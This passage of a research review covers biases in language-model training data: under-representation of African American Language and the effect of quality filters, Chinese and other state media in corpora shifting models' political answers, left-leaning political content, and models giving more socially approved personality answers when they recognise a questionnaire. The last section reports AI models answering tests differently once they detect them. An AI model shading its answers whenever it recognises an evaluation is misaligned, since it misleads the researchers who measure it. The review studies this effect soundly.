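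Deas and colleagues ran a classifier, originally developed on tweets, over 12 mostly English corpora and counted the documents for which African American Language (AAL) was the most likely label. The share was highest in RedPajama-v2, at 0.18%, and lowest in FineWeb-Edu, at 0.0009%, or about one document in 110,000. Dolma and RefinedWeb had 0.12%, C4 had 0.07%, and DCLM-Baseline had 0.01%. They conclude that every corpus under-represents AAL compared with the US population. The right share is hard to determine, because the corpora include writing from other countries and many AAL speakers use mainstream English when they write for the public. But the shares are so small that this uncertainty hardly affects the conclusion.

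RedPajama-v2 has relatively little filtering, while FineWeb-Edu contains only text that a classifier rated as educational. This suggests that filtering lowers AAL's share, but the corpora also differ in their sources. The two versions of C4 allow a fairer comparison because they differ only in the blocklist. Without the blocklist, AAL's share rises from 0.07% to 0.11%, which is still only about one document in 900. The blocklist also changed the mix of AAL features. Omitting "is" or "are", as in "he running", was the most common feature before the blocklist was applied and much less prominent afterward.

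The counts depend on a classifier that was often wrong. Three native speakers of AAL with a background in linguistics read a sample of the texts it had selected from C4. They found features of AAL in 45% of the texts that the classifier had given a 50 to 60% probability of being AAL, but in only 23% of those it had given a probability of 90% or more. Many of the others were lists of search terms and the names of rappers. The true shares could therefore be less than half of the published ones. They could also be higher than published, because the annotators read only texts that the classifier had selected, so the number it missed is unknown.

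The text that the corpora do contain is often a poor guide to how people speak. About 12% of the documents that the classifier selected from C4 shared a sequence of eight tokens with a collection of hip-hop lyrics. Deas and colleagues treat this as a minimum because their collection was incomplete and the search misses altered spellings. But an ordinary phrase can be eight tokens long, so some matches may be accidental.

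Imitation may be a bigger problem. The annotators thought a native speaker was unlikely to have written 51% of the C4 texts in which they did find features of AAL. Most of these did not look as if a person had written them. The rest included forum posts with exaggerated dialect and posts from company social media accounts, one of which urged readers to "ball out by clicking the link below". Annotators can misjudge who wrote a text, but 51% is well above the 21% of human-written AAL texts that annotators doubted in an earlier study.

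### Do the filters reject the dialect?

Deas and colleagues then tested 16 filters on texts from RedPajama-v2. They chose equal numbers of texts that the dialect classifier had labelled as AAL and as White-aligned English, in each case with a probability of at least 80%. Thirteen of the 16 filters gave the White-aligned texts higher scores on average.

The test shows that most filters give low scores to texts the classifier labels as AAL, but it can't show how much of that is due to the dialect. In C4, annotators disagreed with the classifier most often on texts above that 80% threshold. If the RedPajama-v2 texts are similar, many of those labeled AAL may be lists of keywords, which a filter ought to remove. The texts labeled AAL were also about a third shorter on average, and both Gururangan and Lucy found that shorter texts tend to get lower scores.

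A second test used texts from known sources: tweets, hip-hop lyrics and transcripts of recorded conversations with AAL speakers. Of the 16 filters, 11 scored the conversations highest, and 12 scored tweets above lyrics. The test had no conversations in mainstream English for comparison, so the filters may still penalise AAL, but they apparently do not single out its most natural form for removal.

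Natural conversation is scarce online before any filter runs, and this is a larger problem than the filtering. People say far more than they write, and transcripts like the ones in this test are rare on the web. A developer who switched off every filter would get more lyrics, tweets and advertising, but hardly any more conversation. Deas and colleagues suggest that the choice of sources may matter more than the filters.

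Someone could record and transcribe more conversations, much as researchers asked for fuller captions. This would need the speakers' consent, and Deas and colleagues warn that collecting such data without involving the community could harm people's privacy. Speakers also may not want chatbots to talk this way. Deas and colleagues cite a study in which African American users preferred chatbots that answered in mainstream English, so a model may need to understand AAL without imitating it.

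### The case for filters

Much of what filters remove would be of little use to a reader, such as privacy notices that appear on thousands of sites, stray computer code and lists of search terms, and some of it is offensive. Deas and colleagues asked their annotators whether each AAL text would be appropriate for a model to produce and whether it reinforced stereotypes. The blocklist had reduced both problems in C4, though the annotators judged 29% of the remaining texts inappropriate and said 25% reinforced stereotypes. These percentages are rough, because the annotators agreed only slightly about what was appropriate and not at all about what was a stereotype. Writers had often got past the list by changing the spelling of a swear word.

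Removing offensive text can have drawbacks. Stranisci and colleagues cite work by Longpre and colleagues (2024) in which filtering out toxic text made models less likely to produce unsafe text but lowered their scores on standard tests. Mohri and colleagues cite an argument that some toxic text in pretraining is even helpful, because a model that has learned to recognise toxicity is easier to train later not to produce it.

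*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2026) makes a more general case for classifiers like GPT-3's. The researchers trained models with 350 million parameters on text filtered with varying strictness, using five different collections as examples of good text. Stricter filtering generally raised accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. But when the examples were mathematical web pages, very strict filtering lowered accuracy, probably because the selected text was too specialised.

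One might expect this to work because the selected pages resemble the good examples. In fact, for four of the five collections, very strict filtering made models worse at predicting the good examples themselves. The explanation lies in how the classifier scores a page. An ideal classifier, trained on equal amounts of good and ordinary text, gives page x the score

p_good(x) / [p_good(x) + p_web(x)],

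where p_good(x) and p_web(x) are the probabilities of finding the page in the good collection and on the ordinary web. A page can therefore score highly because it is very unusual on the web, even if it is not especially typical of the good collection. The filter is mostly avoiding bad text, and only partly imitating good text.

Nait Saada and colleagues found that a model can do better when trained on web text selected by a quality filter than when trained on the filter's own examples of good text. They first used one filter to build a collection of good text large enough to train on, and a model trained directly on this collection got 50.1% on ARC-Easy. They then used the collection as the examples for a second filter, and a model trained on the top 1% of web text by that filter's scores got 53.8%. They recommend using filters to remove bad data at scale rather than to search for a tiny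 "golden" subset.

They also found that training on the selected text did not help a model predict the lower-scoring text, as it should have if the selected text were better in every way. They conclude that filtering mainly brings training data closer to the material on which researchers test models. Deas and colleagues point out that widely used tests consist of text such as exam questions and video descriptions, and are unlikely to contain AAL. A filter could therefore raise test scores while making a model worse at understanding the dialect, and the tests would not show the decline.

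### What changes in the trained model

Experiments in other languages also favour filtering. In *Assessing the Role of Data Quality in Training Bilingual Language Models* (2025), models with 1.3 billion parameters were 6% more accurate when trained on the highest-scoring data than on the lowest-scoring data. *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025) reports better results when an existing model continued its training on filtered rather than unfiltered Romanian text. Pages about food and dining were about equally common in Romanian and English before filtering. Although both filters were supposed to select for quality, the Romanian one increased the share of these pages and a comparable English one reduced it.

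Mohri and colleagues reached a different conclusion, at least for models trained with plenty of computing power. They trained models of several sizes on a 670-million-token sample of Common Crawl and on five filtered versions of it. Most of the filters helped the smallest model, which had 15 million parameters. For models with 330 million parameters or more, the unfiltered text eventually gave better results than any filtered version. They judged the models by how well they predicted text from C4, from an educational corpus and from a synthetic one. Two of these corpora are products of filtering, so the test did not favour the raw web pages.

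Large models learned something even from pages whose words the researchers had shuffled. A shuffled sentence about Paris and France, for example, still links the two names. Mohri and colleagues expect more harm from pages that look normal but contain falsehoods, but a brief search of Common Crawl found few pages that contradicted the answers to common test questions.

The result depends on how much text and computing power are available. The strictest filter left only about 14 million tokens, which a model had to read repeatedly, while the unfiltered sample had almost 50 times as much. With more text, the advantage of leaving it unfiltered took longer to appear. For a model with a billion parameters, it appeared after about one pass through the 670-million-token sample, but took about ten passes through a sample of 10 billion tokens. For the full 240 trillion tokens, the paper estimates that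 unfiltered text would do better only at around 10^30 arithmetic operations, about 2,000 times its estimate for the largest current training runs.

This may explain why *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) found the opposite for German, where several passes through a small, strictly filtered set gave better results than one pass through a larger, less filtered one. Mohri's results suggest that one pass is often not enough for the extra text to help. So for now, filtering still makes sense for developers who want the best average performance from a limited budget.

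The clearest evidence that average performance can hide losses for particular groups comes from models that learn from images and text. *Multilingual Diversity Improves Vision-Language Representations* (2024) estimates that only a third of the image-text pairs in a random web crawl are in English, yet English pairs are the majority in popular training sets. Some developers use only English pairs. *No Filter* (2024) compared models trained on English-only pairs with models trained on all languages. The English-only models did well on two standard tests, ImageNet and COCO, but learned less about other cultures, and the loss was greatest for poorer communities. Training on all languages and then briefly on English pairs gave good results on the standard tests while keeping much of the cultural knowledge.

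Wiedmann, Zohar and colleagues (2025) tested a different kind of filter in *FineVision*. They assembled 24 million question-and-answer examples, mostly about images, and had models rate each exchange from 1 to 5 on criteria such as formatting and relevance. Keeping a broad range of examples worked better than filtering strictly by these ratings. However, the team had drawn the examples from existing datasets and already cleaned them, so the result is weak evidence about raw web pages.

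Most of the evidence on how text filters affect groups covers only the corpus. Gururangan, Lucy and Deas all measured what filters do to documents, but none of them trained a model on the filtered text. The closest to a test on models is a 2021 study by Xu and colleagues, which Stranisci and colleagues cite as showing that filtering out words associated with a group can make a model worse for that group. The C4 blocklist therefore plausibly makes models worse at understanding AAL, but the studies of the list itself have not shown this.

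A direct test would be fairly simple, since C4 exists both with and without the blocklist. Researchers could train one model on each version and compare how well the two models understand transcripts of real conversations. The difference might be small, though, because neither version contains much natural conversation.

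## State-controlled media in training data

A filter can only keep or discard text that already exists. A government can change what exists, and it has two ways of doing so. It can add material, by telling newspapers what to print or by running news outlets of its own. It can also remove criticism, by deleting it or by making people afraid to write it. (Fear can also produce preference falsification, which adds insincere praise.)

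Suppose that 100 people write about a new tax, 60 against it and 40 in favour. If the government places another 100 favourable articles, criticism falls from 60% of the record to 30%. If censors instead delete half of the criticism, its share falls to 43%. If the government does both, it falls to 18%. The formula from the first section needs one more term to cover this. The corpus share of view v becomes proportional to

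s(v) [N Σ_w p(w) a(v|w) + c(v)],

where N is the number of people who might write and c(v) is the number of statements of view v that the state places. Censors lower s for critical views, and fear changes a.

Most of the evidence concerns added text rather than deleted text, because researchers can still find and count what was added. The main source is a *Nature* article by Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), *State media control influences large language models*, which combines six studies, five of them about China. They accept that each study's results have other possible explanations, but argue that state control of the media best fits all six.

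### Scripted news in an open corpus

The first study looked for Chinese state media in CulturaX, an open corpus derived from Common Crawl. The researchers compared the corpus's Chinese documents, about 189 million in total, with two collections of what they call state-coordinated media. One contains 530,694 newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022 that earlier work had traced to central government scripts. The other contains 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought.

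A document counted as a match if it shared enough five-word sequences with a state-coordinated article. Overlap was measured by cosine similarity, with a threshold of 0.2. This score is 0 when two documents share no sequences and 1 when they contain the same sequences in the same proportions. Two research assistants read pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3. One judged that in 86% of the pairs, one document had copied the other or both had copied a common source. The other assistant's figure was 95%.

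About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese part of CulturaX. Among documents with political keywords, such as the names of leaders and institutions, the rate ranged from 3.28% to 23.98%. Among documents about football and the weather, it was close to the overall rate.

Known government or news sites supplied 12% of the matching documents and 8% of all the Chinese documents. A developer who removed all of these sites would therefore leave most of the matching documents in the corpus. The ten domains with the most matches include those of a biotechnology company and a machine manufacturer.

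The 1.64% is the share of pages that matched, not the share of the corpus that is propaganda. Most matching pages contained only some overlapping passages, often among unrelated material, and a page that quoted a script to criticise it could also match. But the two collections cover only part of what the Chinese state writes, so the figure could understate the state's influence. Matches are also about 41 times as numerous as pages from Chinese Wikipedia, but the article counted Wikipedia pages by web address, which misses copies on other sites. When the researchers matched Wikipedia's text in the same way, the ratio was about 12.

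### Phrases that commercial models can complete

OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their training corpora, so the second study looked for indirect signs of the same material. Language models can sometimes reproduce text from their training data, especially text that occurs many times. Waight and colleagues selected 1,000 phrases of 20 words most typical of state-coordinated media, and about as many typical of other Chinese web pages. They gave five GPT and Claude models the first ten words of each phrase. A completion counted as memorised if changing fewer than 40% of its characters would turn it into the real ending.

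The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state-coordinated phrases, a rate at least as high as for the ordinary phrases. Many of the ordinary phrases were standard notices, such as a website's statement that it does not endorse the articles it reprints. The state-coordinated phrases were less predictable than the ordinary ones by a statistical measure, so the result is not explained by their being easier to guess.

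Many of the state phrases were political slogans, which a model could have learned from an encyclopedia or a foreign newspaper. Another test used three-sentence passages chosen at random from scripted articles that many newspapers had printed. The models reproduced some of these too, which is better evidence that whole articles were in the training data. The completion rates do not show how much of a corpus came from state media, or whether that material affected the models' output about politics.

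### Training a model on scripted news

The third study tested the effect directly. The researchers continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13b, an open model from Meta whose original corpus contained very little Chinese. They made three versions, each with 64,000 examples of a different kind of Chinese text:

- news articles that the government had scripted;
- unscripted articles from Chinese newspapers, matched to the scripted ones by broad topic, year and length;
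- other web pages from CulturaX, without the documents that resembled state-coordinated media.

They then gave every version the same post-training, mostly in English, and asked it in Chinese 144 questions about China. They used GPT-4o to compare each answer with one from the original model, which had received the same post-training. The version trained on only 6,400 examples of scripted news gave the answer more favourable to the Chinese government almost 80% of the time.

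All three kinds of text made the answers more favourable, but scripted news had the largest effect. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the one trained on ordinary web pages answered yes. The model trained on unscripted news answered no and described a hybrid system, while the one trained on scripted news called China a democratic country.

The comparison with unscripted news helps rule out the possibility that the change came from training on any Chinese text, or on any Chinese newspapers. Scripted and unscripted articles share a language, a style and a period, so the difference in their effects probably comes from the government's scripts. However, the match was imperfect because its topics were as broad as "local politics", and scripted articles may have contained more about the leaders and institutions in the test questions. The comparison also leaves out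 part of the effect of media control, because the unscripted articles came from state-controlled newspapers too.

The study shows that state media can change a model's answers, but it doesn't show how much state media has changed those of ChatGPT or Claude. Llama was trained on the added articles last, and text that comes late in training tends to have more influence. In a commercial corpus, such articles are mixed with far more text of other kinds. The 80% figure is how often an answer was more favourable and doesn't measure the size of the difference. Repeating the experiment with Llama 3.1 led to the same conclusions. The effect of the added text was weaker when the researchers translated the post-training examples into Chinese.

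The effect also spread to other languages, most strongly to traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many characters with the simplified Chinese of the added text. English answers changed less. If the same happens in commercial models, they should answer more favourably about China's government when asked in Chinese than in English.

### The same questions in Chinese and English

The fourth study tested this prediction. The researchers asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in both languages, such as whether a named leader is an autocrat. They then translated one answer of each pair so that both were in the same language. Nine research assistants, who did not know which answer was which, judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable to China 75.3% of the time. On questions about other countries, they judged it more favourable to the country or leader in question 52.8% of the time,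 about what guessing would give.

A larger version used language models as judges. The Chinese-prompted answer about China was more favourable in 73% of comparisons for GPT-3.5, 84% for GPT-4o, 69% for Claude Sonnet and 88% for Claude Opus. The larger model from each company showed the bigger difference. Answers about Russia and North Korea also tended to be more favourable in Chinese, while those about the United States and the United Kingdom showed no clear pattern. The judges may themselves be biased, but correcting the results with a sample of human judgments barely changed them.

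The fifth study used real users' questions: 822 from WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations, and 130 from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. All of them mentioned Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. The difference between the languages appeared again, so it is not limited to questions that researchers invent. But the study did not follow the people who asked, so it can't show whether such answers change anyone's opinion. Such questions are also a small share of what people ask. The researchers estimated that only about 1.7% of the Chinese conversations in WildChat concerned Chinese politics, and nearly half of those were requests to write something, such as a school essay.

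### Press freedom in 37 countries

China is only one country, and its system of media control is unusually powerful. The sixth study covered 37 other countries. Each is home to at least 70% of the speakers of its national language, so its own media probably supply much of the text in that language. The researchers asked four GPT and Claude models 4,941 questions about these countries' leaders and institutions, in English and in each country's national language.

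The less press freedom a country had, the more the models' answers in its national language tended to favour its government compared with their answers in English. In the countries with the freest press, answers in the national language were about as favourable as those in English, or slightly less so. The pattern persisted when the researchers used other measures of media freedom or replaced English with Spanish. When they replaced English with Chinese, it persisted for three of the four models.

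This extends the finding beyond China, but it is a correlation among 37 countries, only six of which fall in the lowest category of press freedom. Those six are India, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Türkiye, Turkmenistan and Vietnam, which differ from Denmark or Norway in many ways other than press freedom. The researchers also did not trace state media through the training data of these countries as they had for China.

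The GPT and Claude models in these comparisons date from 2024 or earlier. In 2026, Waight and colleagues repeated the phrase test, the comparison of Chinese with English and the 37-country study on the newest models then available. They report that the results replicated and present the new tests on a companion website. The article has no figures for the newer models, so the percentages given here may no longer hold.

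### Language, culture or post-training?

Chinese-prompted answers to the questions about other countries were not uniformly more favourable, which counts against the possibility that models are just more polite in some languages than in others. The 37-country study included a similar check using questions about the United States and China in each national language. The answers generally did not follow the same pattern, although those in the languages of less free countries tended to favour China somewhat.

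Culture is harder to rule out. People in China may think better of their government than English speakers do, and write accordingly. Ordinary Chinese web pages made Llama's answers more favourable, so some of the difference between languages could exist without any scripts. Patriotism alone does not explain the 37-country result, because Danes and Norwegians might then show it too. But culture and media control are difficult to separate even in principle, because a government that controls the news for decades probably changes what people believe and what they write without instruction.

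The commercial comparisons do not rule out post-training either. A company may use fewer examples in Chinese than in English, or raters whose views differ between the two languages. The experiment with Llama avoids this problem because every version received the same post-training, but it also showed that the language of post-training can change the size of the effect. Comparing commercial base models would help, because raters could not have created a gap between Chinese and English that existed before post-training. Outside researchers seldom have access to those models.

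Waight and colleagues also compared GPT-4o with DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose answers were more favourable to China on 99% of the prompts. This comparison mixes several causes, because the two models differ in their corpora and post-training, and Chinese law requires public chatbots to follow "core socialist values".

Together, the six studies are strong evidence that Chinese state media is in the training data of commercial models and that text of this kind can change their answers. They do not show how much of the difference between a model's answers in different languages state media causes. A developer could remove that difference without removing state media from the corpus, for example by translating every question into English first.

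### What censors remove

Deletion, alteration and self-censorship can remove forbidden views from text. A model trained on that text may give those views less space, even if its training data contains no scripted articles. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* (Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt, 2025) calls this censorship bias.

The test uses the two scripts of written Chinese. People in mainland China mostly use simplified characters, while those in Taiwan and Hong Kong mostly use traditional ones. The same question can be written in either script with identical words and grammar. Computers store the two sets of characters under different codes, so a model can associate each script with different texts. Comparing the two scripts avoids most of the translation problems of comparing Chinese with English.

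The researchers asked seven models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta to describe subjects that Chinese censors restrict, including 582 keywords and 500 political prisoners. They used 491 ordinary nouns for comparison. When asked about the Uyghurs in simplified characters, ChatGPT described their language, farming and festivals, and ended by mentioning "some tense relations" with Han people. When asked in traditional characters, it described surveillance, camps and genocide. The answer in simplified characters contains little that is false but mainly omits information.

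Few of the results are as clear as this example. The study used four measures:

- how often the model refused to answer;
- how much positive or negative opinion the answers expressed;
- whether a classifier labelled the answers as resembling censored text;
- how closely the answers associated each subject with positive and negative adjectives.

Every model showed what Ahmed and colleagues counted as evidence of censorship bias on at least one measure, but only GPT-4o did so on all four when the questions were in Chinese. The refusals are weak evidence because any significant difference between simplified and traditional characters counted, and five of the seven models refused more often in traditional characters. If censorship had caused the refusals, one would expect more of them in simplified characters. Excluding refusals, 11 of the remaining 21 comparisons support the hypothesis of censorship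 bias.

The classifier has a different weakness. It was trained to tell censored from uncensored text using Baidu Baike, a mainland encyclopedia, and Chinese Wikipedia, which differ in more than censorship. It correctly labelled 93% of news articles from Chinese state media and 87% of those from the Chinese edition of *The New York Times*, although it was not trained on news articles. That is a good result, but the two groups of articles also differ in style and choice of subject.

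Text from Taiwan and Hong Kong is not neutral either. Many people there have their own reasons to criticise Beijing, so the gap between the scripts does not measure how much mainland censors removed. In the Llama experiment, scripted news in simplified characters strongly affected answers in traditional ones, so state media may also influence both sides of the comparison and make the gap too small. A more direct estimate would need copies of posts made before censors deleted them.

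### State media in other languages

The 1.64% figure covers one language. For *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) searched two large open corpora, FineWeb (English) and FineWeb-2 (other languages), for pages from state media websites. They found 118 million articles in 114 languages.

The definition of state media includes independent public broadcasters such as the BBC, so the total does not measure propaganda. The table separately shows outlets whose editorial line is controlled by a state, according to the State Media Monitor database. The last column is the product of the other two.

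| Language | State media, % of all pages | Controlled outlets, % of state media pages | Controlled outlets, % of all pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8 | 58.5 | 10.4 |
| Belarusian | 7.8 | 59.9 | 4.7 |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Serbian (Latin script) | 7.0 | 95.5 | 6.7 |
| Hausa | 7.0 | 2.7 | 0.2 |
| Khmer | 6.8 | 85.1 | 5.8 |
| Arabic | 5.3 | 83.3 | 4.4 |

The highest shares are mostly in languages with little other text online. Russian state outlets publish an enormous amount, but state media makes up only 1.0% of Russian pages because there is so much other Russian text. For Chinese the figure is 0.2%, far below the 1.64% in CulturaX, but both the corpora and the methods differ. Li and colleagues counted only pages on the outlets' own websites, so they would miss a government script on a machine manufacturer's site. Their figures for other languages may be too low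 for the same reason. The controlled pages in a language may also come from an unexpected government, because the database has classed the US government's foreign broadcasters, such as Voice of America, as controlled since 2025.

Controlled outlets supplied 39% of English-language state media pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025. The latest jump came mainly because many independent broadcasters began to block crawlers in 2024, and the number of their pages fell several-fold. Over the whole period, state media declined from 0.36% of English pages to 0.19%, so controlled outlets' share of all English pages rose only from about 0.14% to about 0.18%. The result still supports a concern that Waight and colleagues raise about future corpora. Independent publishers need revenue, so they have reasons to block crawlers, while a government that wants people to read its news can offer it for free.

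### State outlets in AI citations

Chatbots that search the web can also retrieve state media when they answer a question, whatever their training data contains. In an experiment on territorial disputes, Li and colleagues found that giving a model articles from a country's state media shifted its answers towards that country's claims. The shift was largest with articles in English, which governments write for foreign readers.

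Whether chatbots favour state-controlled news outlets seems to depend on the language of the question. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (Carragher and Carley, 2026) compared how often five AI systems cited news sites with how many visitors the sites had. For questions in English, it found no general preference for state-controlled outlets. In the median country, these outlets' share of citations was between 0.5 and 1.0 times their share of visits, depending on the system.

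A second dataset included questions in other languages. When people asked in their national language, 16.7% of the citations to their country's outlets went to state-controlled ones, compared with 6.0% when they asked in English. Russia and China account for most of the difference. State-controlled outlets were also cited 1.65 times as often as commercial outlets with similar traffic. This gap came mostly from commercial outlets, which received only 0.61 times the share of citations their traffic would predict, while state-controlled outlets received almost exactly the predicted share. Paywalls or blocked crawlers could be part of the reason.

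This second dataset contained only 2,961 relevant citations from 16 countries, and Carragher and Carley say statistical claims based on it are difficult to defend. It also concerns what a system finds when it searches, so it is not evidence about training data. A model could cite no state outlets and still repeat phrases it learned from them.

### Political slant without a coordinator

A corpus can lean politically even if no government is trying to influence it. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) examined English documents from six open datasets used to train three families of models. They used language models to label each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

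In the four pretraining datasets, about 5% of documents on average had a political leaning, with 1.7 to 2.6 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. The two post-training datasets contained less political text, about 2%, but the ratio was higher, at 6.3 to 1 in a set of example answers and 4.5 to 1 in a set of preference data. The labelling may understate the slant, because in a test on news articles it missed left-leaning documents more often than right-leaning ones.

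The researchers then compared the documents' positions on eight policy issues, such as migration and welfare, with the models' answers to statements from European voting guides, and found an average correlation of 0.88. One of the models, OLMo 3, has public data and checkpoints for several stages of training. Its base model already leaned in the same direction as the later versions on every issue, so post-training did not create the slant, though it may have strengthened it.

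The correlation of 0.88 is weaker evidence than it appears that the data caused the answers, because it rests on only eight issues. The pretraining datasets also had very similar positions, with an average correlation of 0.96 between them, so a model would correlate well even with a dataset that its developers had never used. Ceron and colleagues accept that they have not shown causation. Showing it would require changing the political mix of a corpus and training a model on it, much as the Llama experiment did with scripted news.

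The counts also don't explain why the datasets lean left. People who write long public documents in English may be further left than the population, some kinds of publisher may be easier to crawl, or filters may keep some topics more often than others. The datasets went through different filters and still leaned the same way, so the filters are less likely to be the main cause. Researchers studying the Chinese articles could compare newspapers with a known script, but there is no such script for a left-right lean, and no agreed figure for how a corpus should be balanced.

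## Personality questionnaires and socially approved answers

People conceal opinions even where no government would punish them for voicing them. Survey researchers measure how often this happens with methods such as the list experiment, which estimates how many people hold an unpopular view without asking anyone to admit to it.

Suppose a researcher wants to know how many of 1,000 officials privately oppose the headscarf rule. She splits them at random into two groups of 500. One group reads four harmless statements, such as "I enjoy football", and the other reads the same four plus "The headscarf rule is wrong". The officials report only how many statements they agree with, so someone who answers "3" doesn't reveal which three. The average count is 2.1 in the first group and 2.4 in the second. Because the split was random, both groups should agree with the harmless statements about equally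 often, so the extra 0.3 comes from the fifth statement, and about 30% of the officials agree with it. If only 10% say so when she asks them directly, roughly 20% are hiding their view.

According to *Hidden Topics* (Chupilkin, 2026), the method works only if the sensitive statement does not change people's answers to the others and people report their totals truthfully. Anyone who agrees with all five statements reveals their answer to the sensitive one, so researchers choose the harmless statements so that few people will agree with all of them. The method is also imprecise. If the counts have a standard deviation of 1, the estimate of 30% has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, compared with 3 points for asking all 1,000 officials directly.

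Web text has no such check, because people chose what to publish and nobody randomly assigned them to write more or less privately. Pseudonymous posts may be franker than signed ones, but different people write them, so the difference between the two doesn't show how much the writers of signed posts conceal.

### A personality test in batches

In people, social desirability bias is a gap between the approved answer and the accurate one. A language model has no social life or sleep habits to misreport, so there is no accurate answer to compare with. In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) instead measured whether a model's answers change when the prompt makes it obvious that the questions come from a personality test. They were the first to report that the answers do change.

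The study used a 100-item questionnaire on the Big Five, the personality traits that psychologists measure most often. Most people would like to score low on neuroticism, a tendency towards worry and stress, and high on the other four. The models rated each item from 1 to 5. Each prompt contained one or several items and began a new session, so the models had no access to their answers to earlier prompts. The table shows GPT-4's average scores.

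| Trait | One item per prompt | 20 items per prompt | Change in human standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 | +1.40 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 | +1.42 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 | +0.89 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 | +1.20 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 | −1.11 |

The average change was 1.20 human standard deviations, enough to move a person from the middle of the population to about the 88th percentile. Other models shifted in the same direction. The change from one item per prompt to ten was 1.06 standard deviations for GPT-4, 0.98 for Llama 3, 0.62 for Claude 3 Opus and 0.18 for Llama 2.

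Recognising the test seems to affect the models' answers. Given five random items, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 could identify them as coming from a personality survey more than 90% of the time. Telling GPT-4 that it was taking a Big Five test had about the same effect as putting five items in the prompt. Shuffling the items made little difference, so the effect doesn't depend on a particular order. Paraphrasing them didn't remove it either, so the models were probably not just repeating memorised answers to the original wording.

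Another control was reverse coding, which rewords an item so that agreement indicates the opposite end of the trait. "I make friends easily" might become "I don't make friends easily". This tests for acquiescence, a habit of agreeing with statements regardless of their content. If longer prompts only made GPT-4 agree more, it would look more sociable on the first wording and less sociable on the second. Its answers still moved towards the desirable end when every item was reversed, so acquiescence can't be the whole explanation.

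Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content, could explain part of the shift toward socially approved answers. The shift was 1.15 standard deviations when every item was worded positively, but only 0.54 when every item was reversed. If the two tendencies simply add up, acquiescence raises the first figure and lowers the second by the same amount, so their average, about 0.85, is the shift that acquiescence does not explain. The reversed items also contained negations, which may have affected the answers in other ways.

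### Which answers are distorted?

These controls don't show that the single-item answers are more accurate. GPT-4's single-item averages were mostly close to 3, the middle of the scale, but noncommittal answers to isolated questions would also produce averages like these.

In *Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models*, O'Malley (2026) asked GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o1-mini and o1 to complete health questionnaires as a random member of the public. The questionnaires covered anxiety, depression, alcohol and lifestyle. In 14 of the 16 combinations of model and questionnaire, the answers were significantly healthier when a single prompt contained the whole questionnaire. GPT-4o mini's average on a 27-point depression scale, for example, fell from 17.5 to 5.6.

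But the average person scores about 3 on that scale. The single-item answers portrayed a random member of the public as seriously depressed, and seeing the whole questionnaire made the answers more realistic. Each of the 14 shifts brought the score closer to the published population average. People may understate their symptoms in surveys, but probably not by enough to close a gap of 14 points. O'Malley accepts that the experiment can't separate the effect of recognizing a test from other effects of a longer prompt, such as a possible tendency to choose middle answers.

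Midpoint answers can't fully explain the personality results, because models end up well beyond the human average. In *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents*, GPT-5 averaged 4.69 for conscientiousness, compared with 3.55 for people, and 2.11 for neuroticism, compared with 3.04. But GPT-5 scored no higher than people on extraversion, which most people also value. These scores show that a newer model still describes itself favourably, but not whether it does so more when it recognises a test. The newest model in the two batch experiments dates from December 2024.

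### Pretraining or post-training?

The first of two main explanations for these favourable answers is that models learn them in pretraining. The web contains completed questionnaires and dating profiles, in which people usually present themselves well, and advice on passing employers' personality tests. A model that predicts such text accurately would continue a questionnaire with flattering answers. This would be a source distortion, passed on from the way people describe themselves.

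The second possibility is that developers create the behaviour in post-training by rewarding answers that suit a calm and friendly assistant. When asked to describe itself, the model then describes that assistant. In that case, the answers may fairly describe how the model usually writes, and "bias" is a misleading word for them.

Salecha and colleagues did not examine training data or compare base models with post-trained ones. In a Stanford HAI interview (*Large Language Models Just Want To Be Liked*, 2025), Salecha said the effect was "really hard to nail" down to one phase of training, though he suspected the choice of data had some influence. His co-author Johannes Eichstaedt pointed to both the training data and human feedback.

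Comparisons of base and post-trained models mostly support the second explanation. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave questionnaires to six small base models and their post-trained versions. The post-trained versions described themselves as more open, more agreeable and less neurotic, and their answers varied less when the researchers repeated the questions. The paper puts the difference in openness at about 1.5 standard deviations, but this seems to misread a logistic regression coefficient, so the direction is more reliable than the size. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) likewise found higher scores on desirable traits in post-trained versions of Llama 2 and Mixtral, while the scores of a large base model, PaLM, hardly varied.

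*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025) examines how post-training might have this effect. It is often obvious which trait a questionnaire item measures. "Has a forgiving nature", for example, is plainly about agreeableness. The researchers rewrote 84 items to make this less obvious, changing "is talkative", for instance, to "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say".

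They then calculated how much of the variation in a model's scores depended on which value an item was meant to measure, such as benevolence or power. On the original values questionnaire, this share rose from 42% in four base models to 61% in their post-trained versions. On the rewritten items, it stayed at about 45%. Post-training therefore seems to strengthen a model's response to items it can easily recognise. But chance alone would give a share of about 23%, so the base models were already treating items about the same value alike. A plausible explanation is that models learn in pretraining what such questions measure, and in post-training to give the approved answers more consistently. The evidence for this is limited, because there were only four pairs of models and the personality questionnaire showed no similar pattern.

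### The Narcissus Hypothesis

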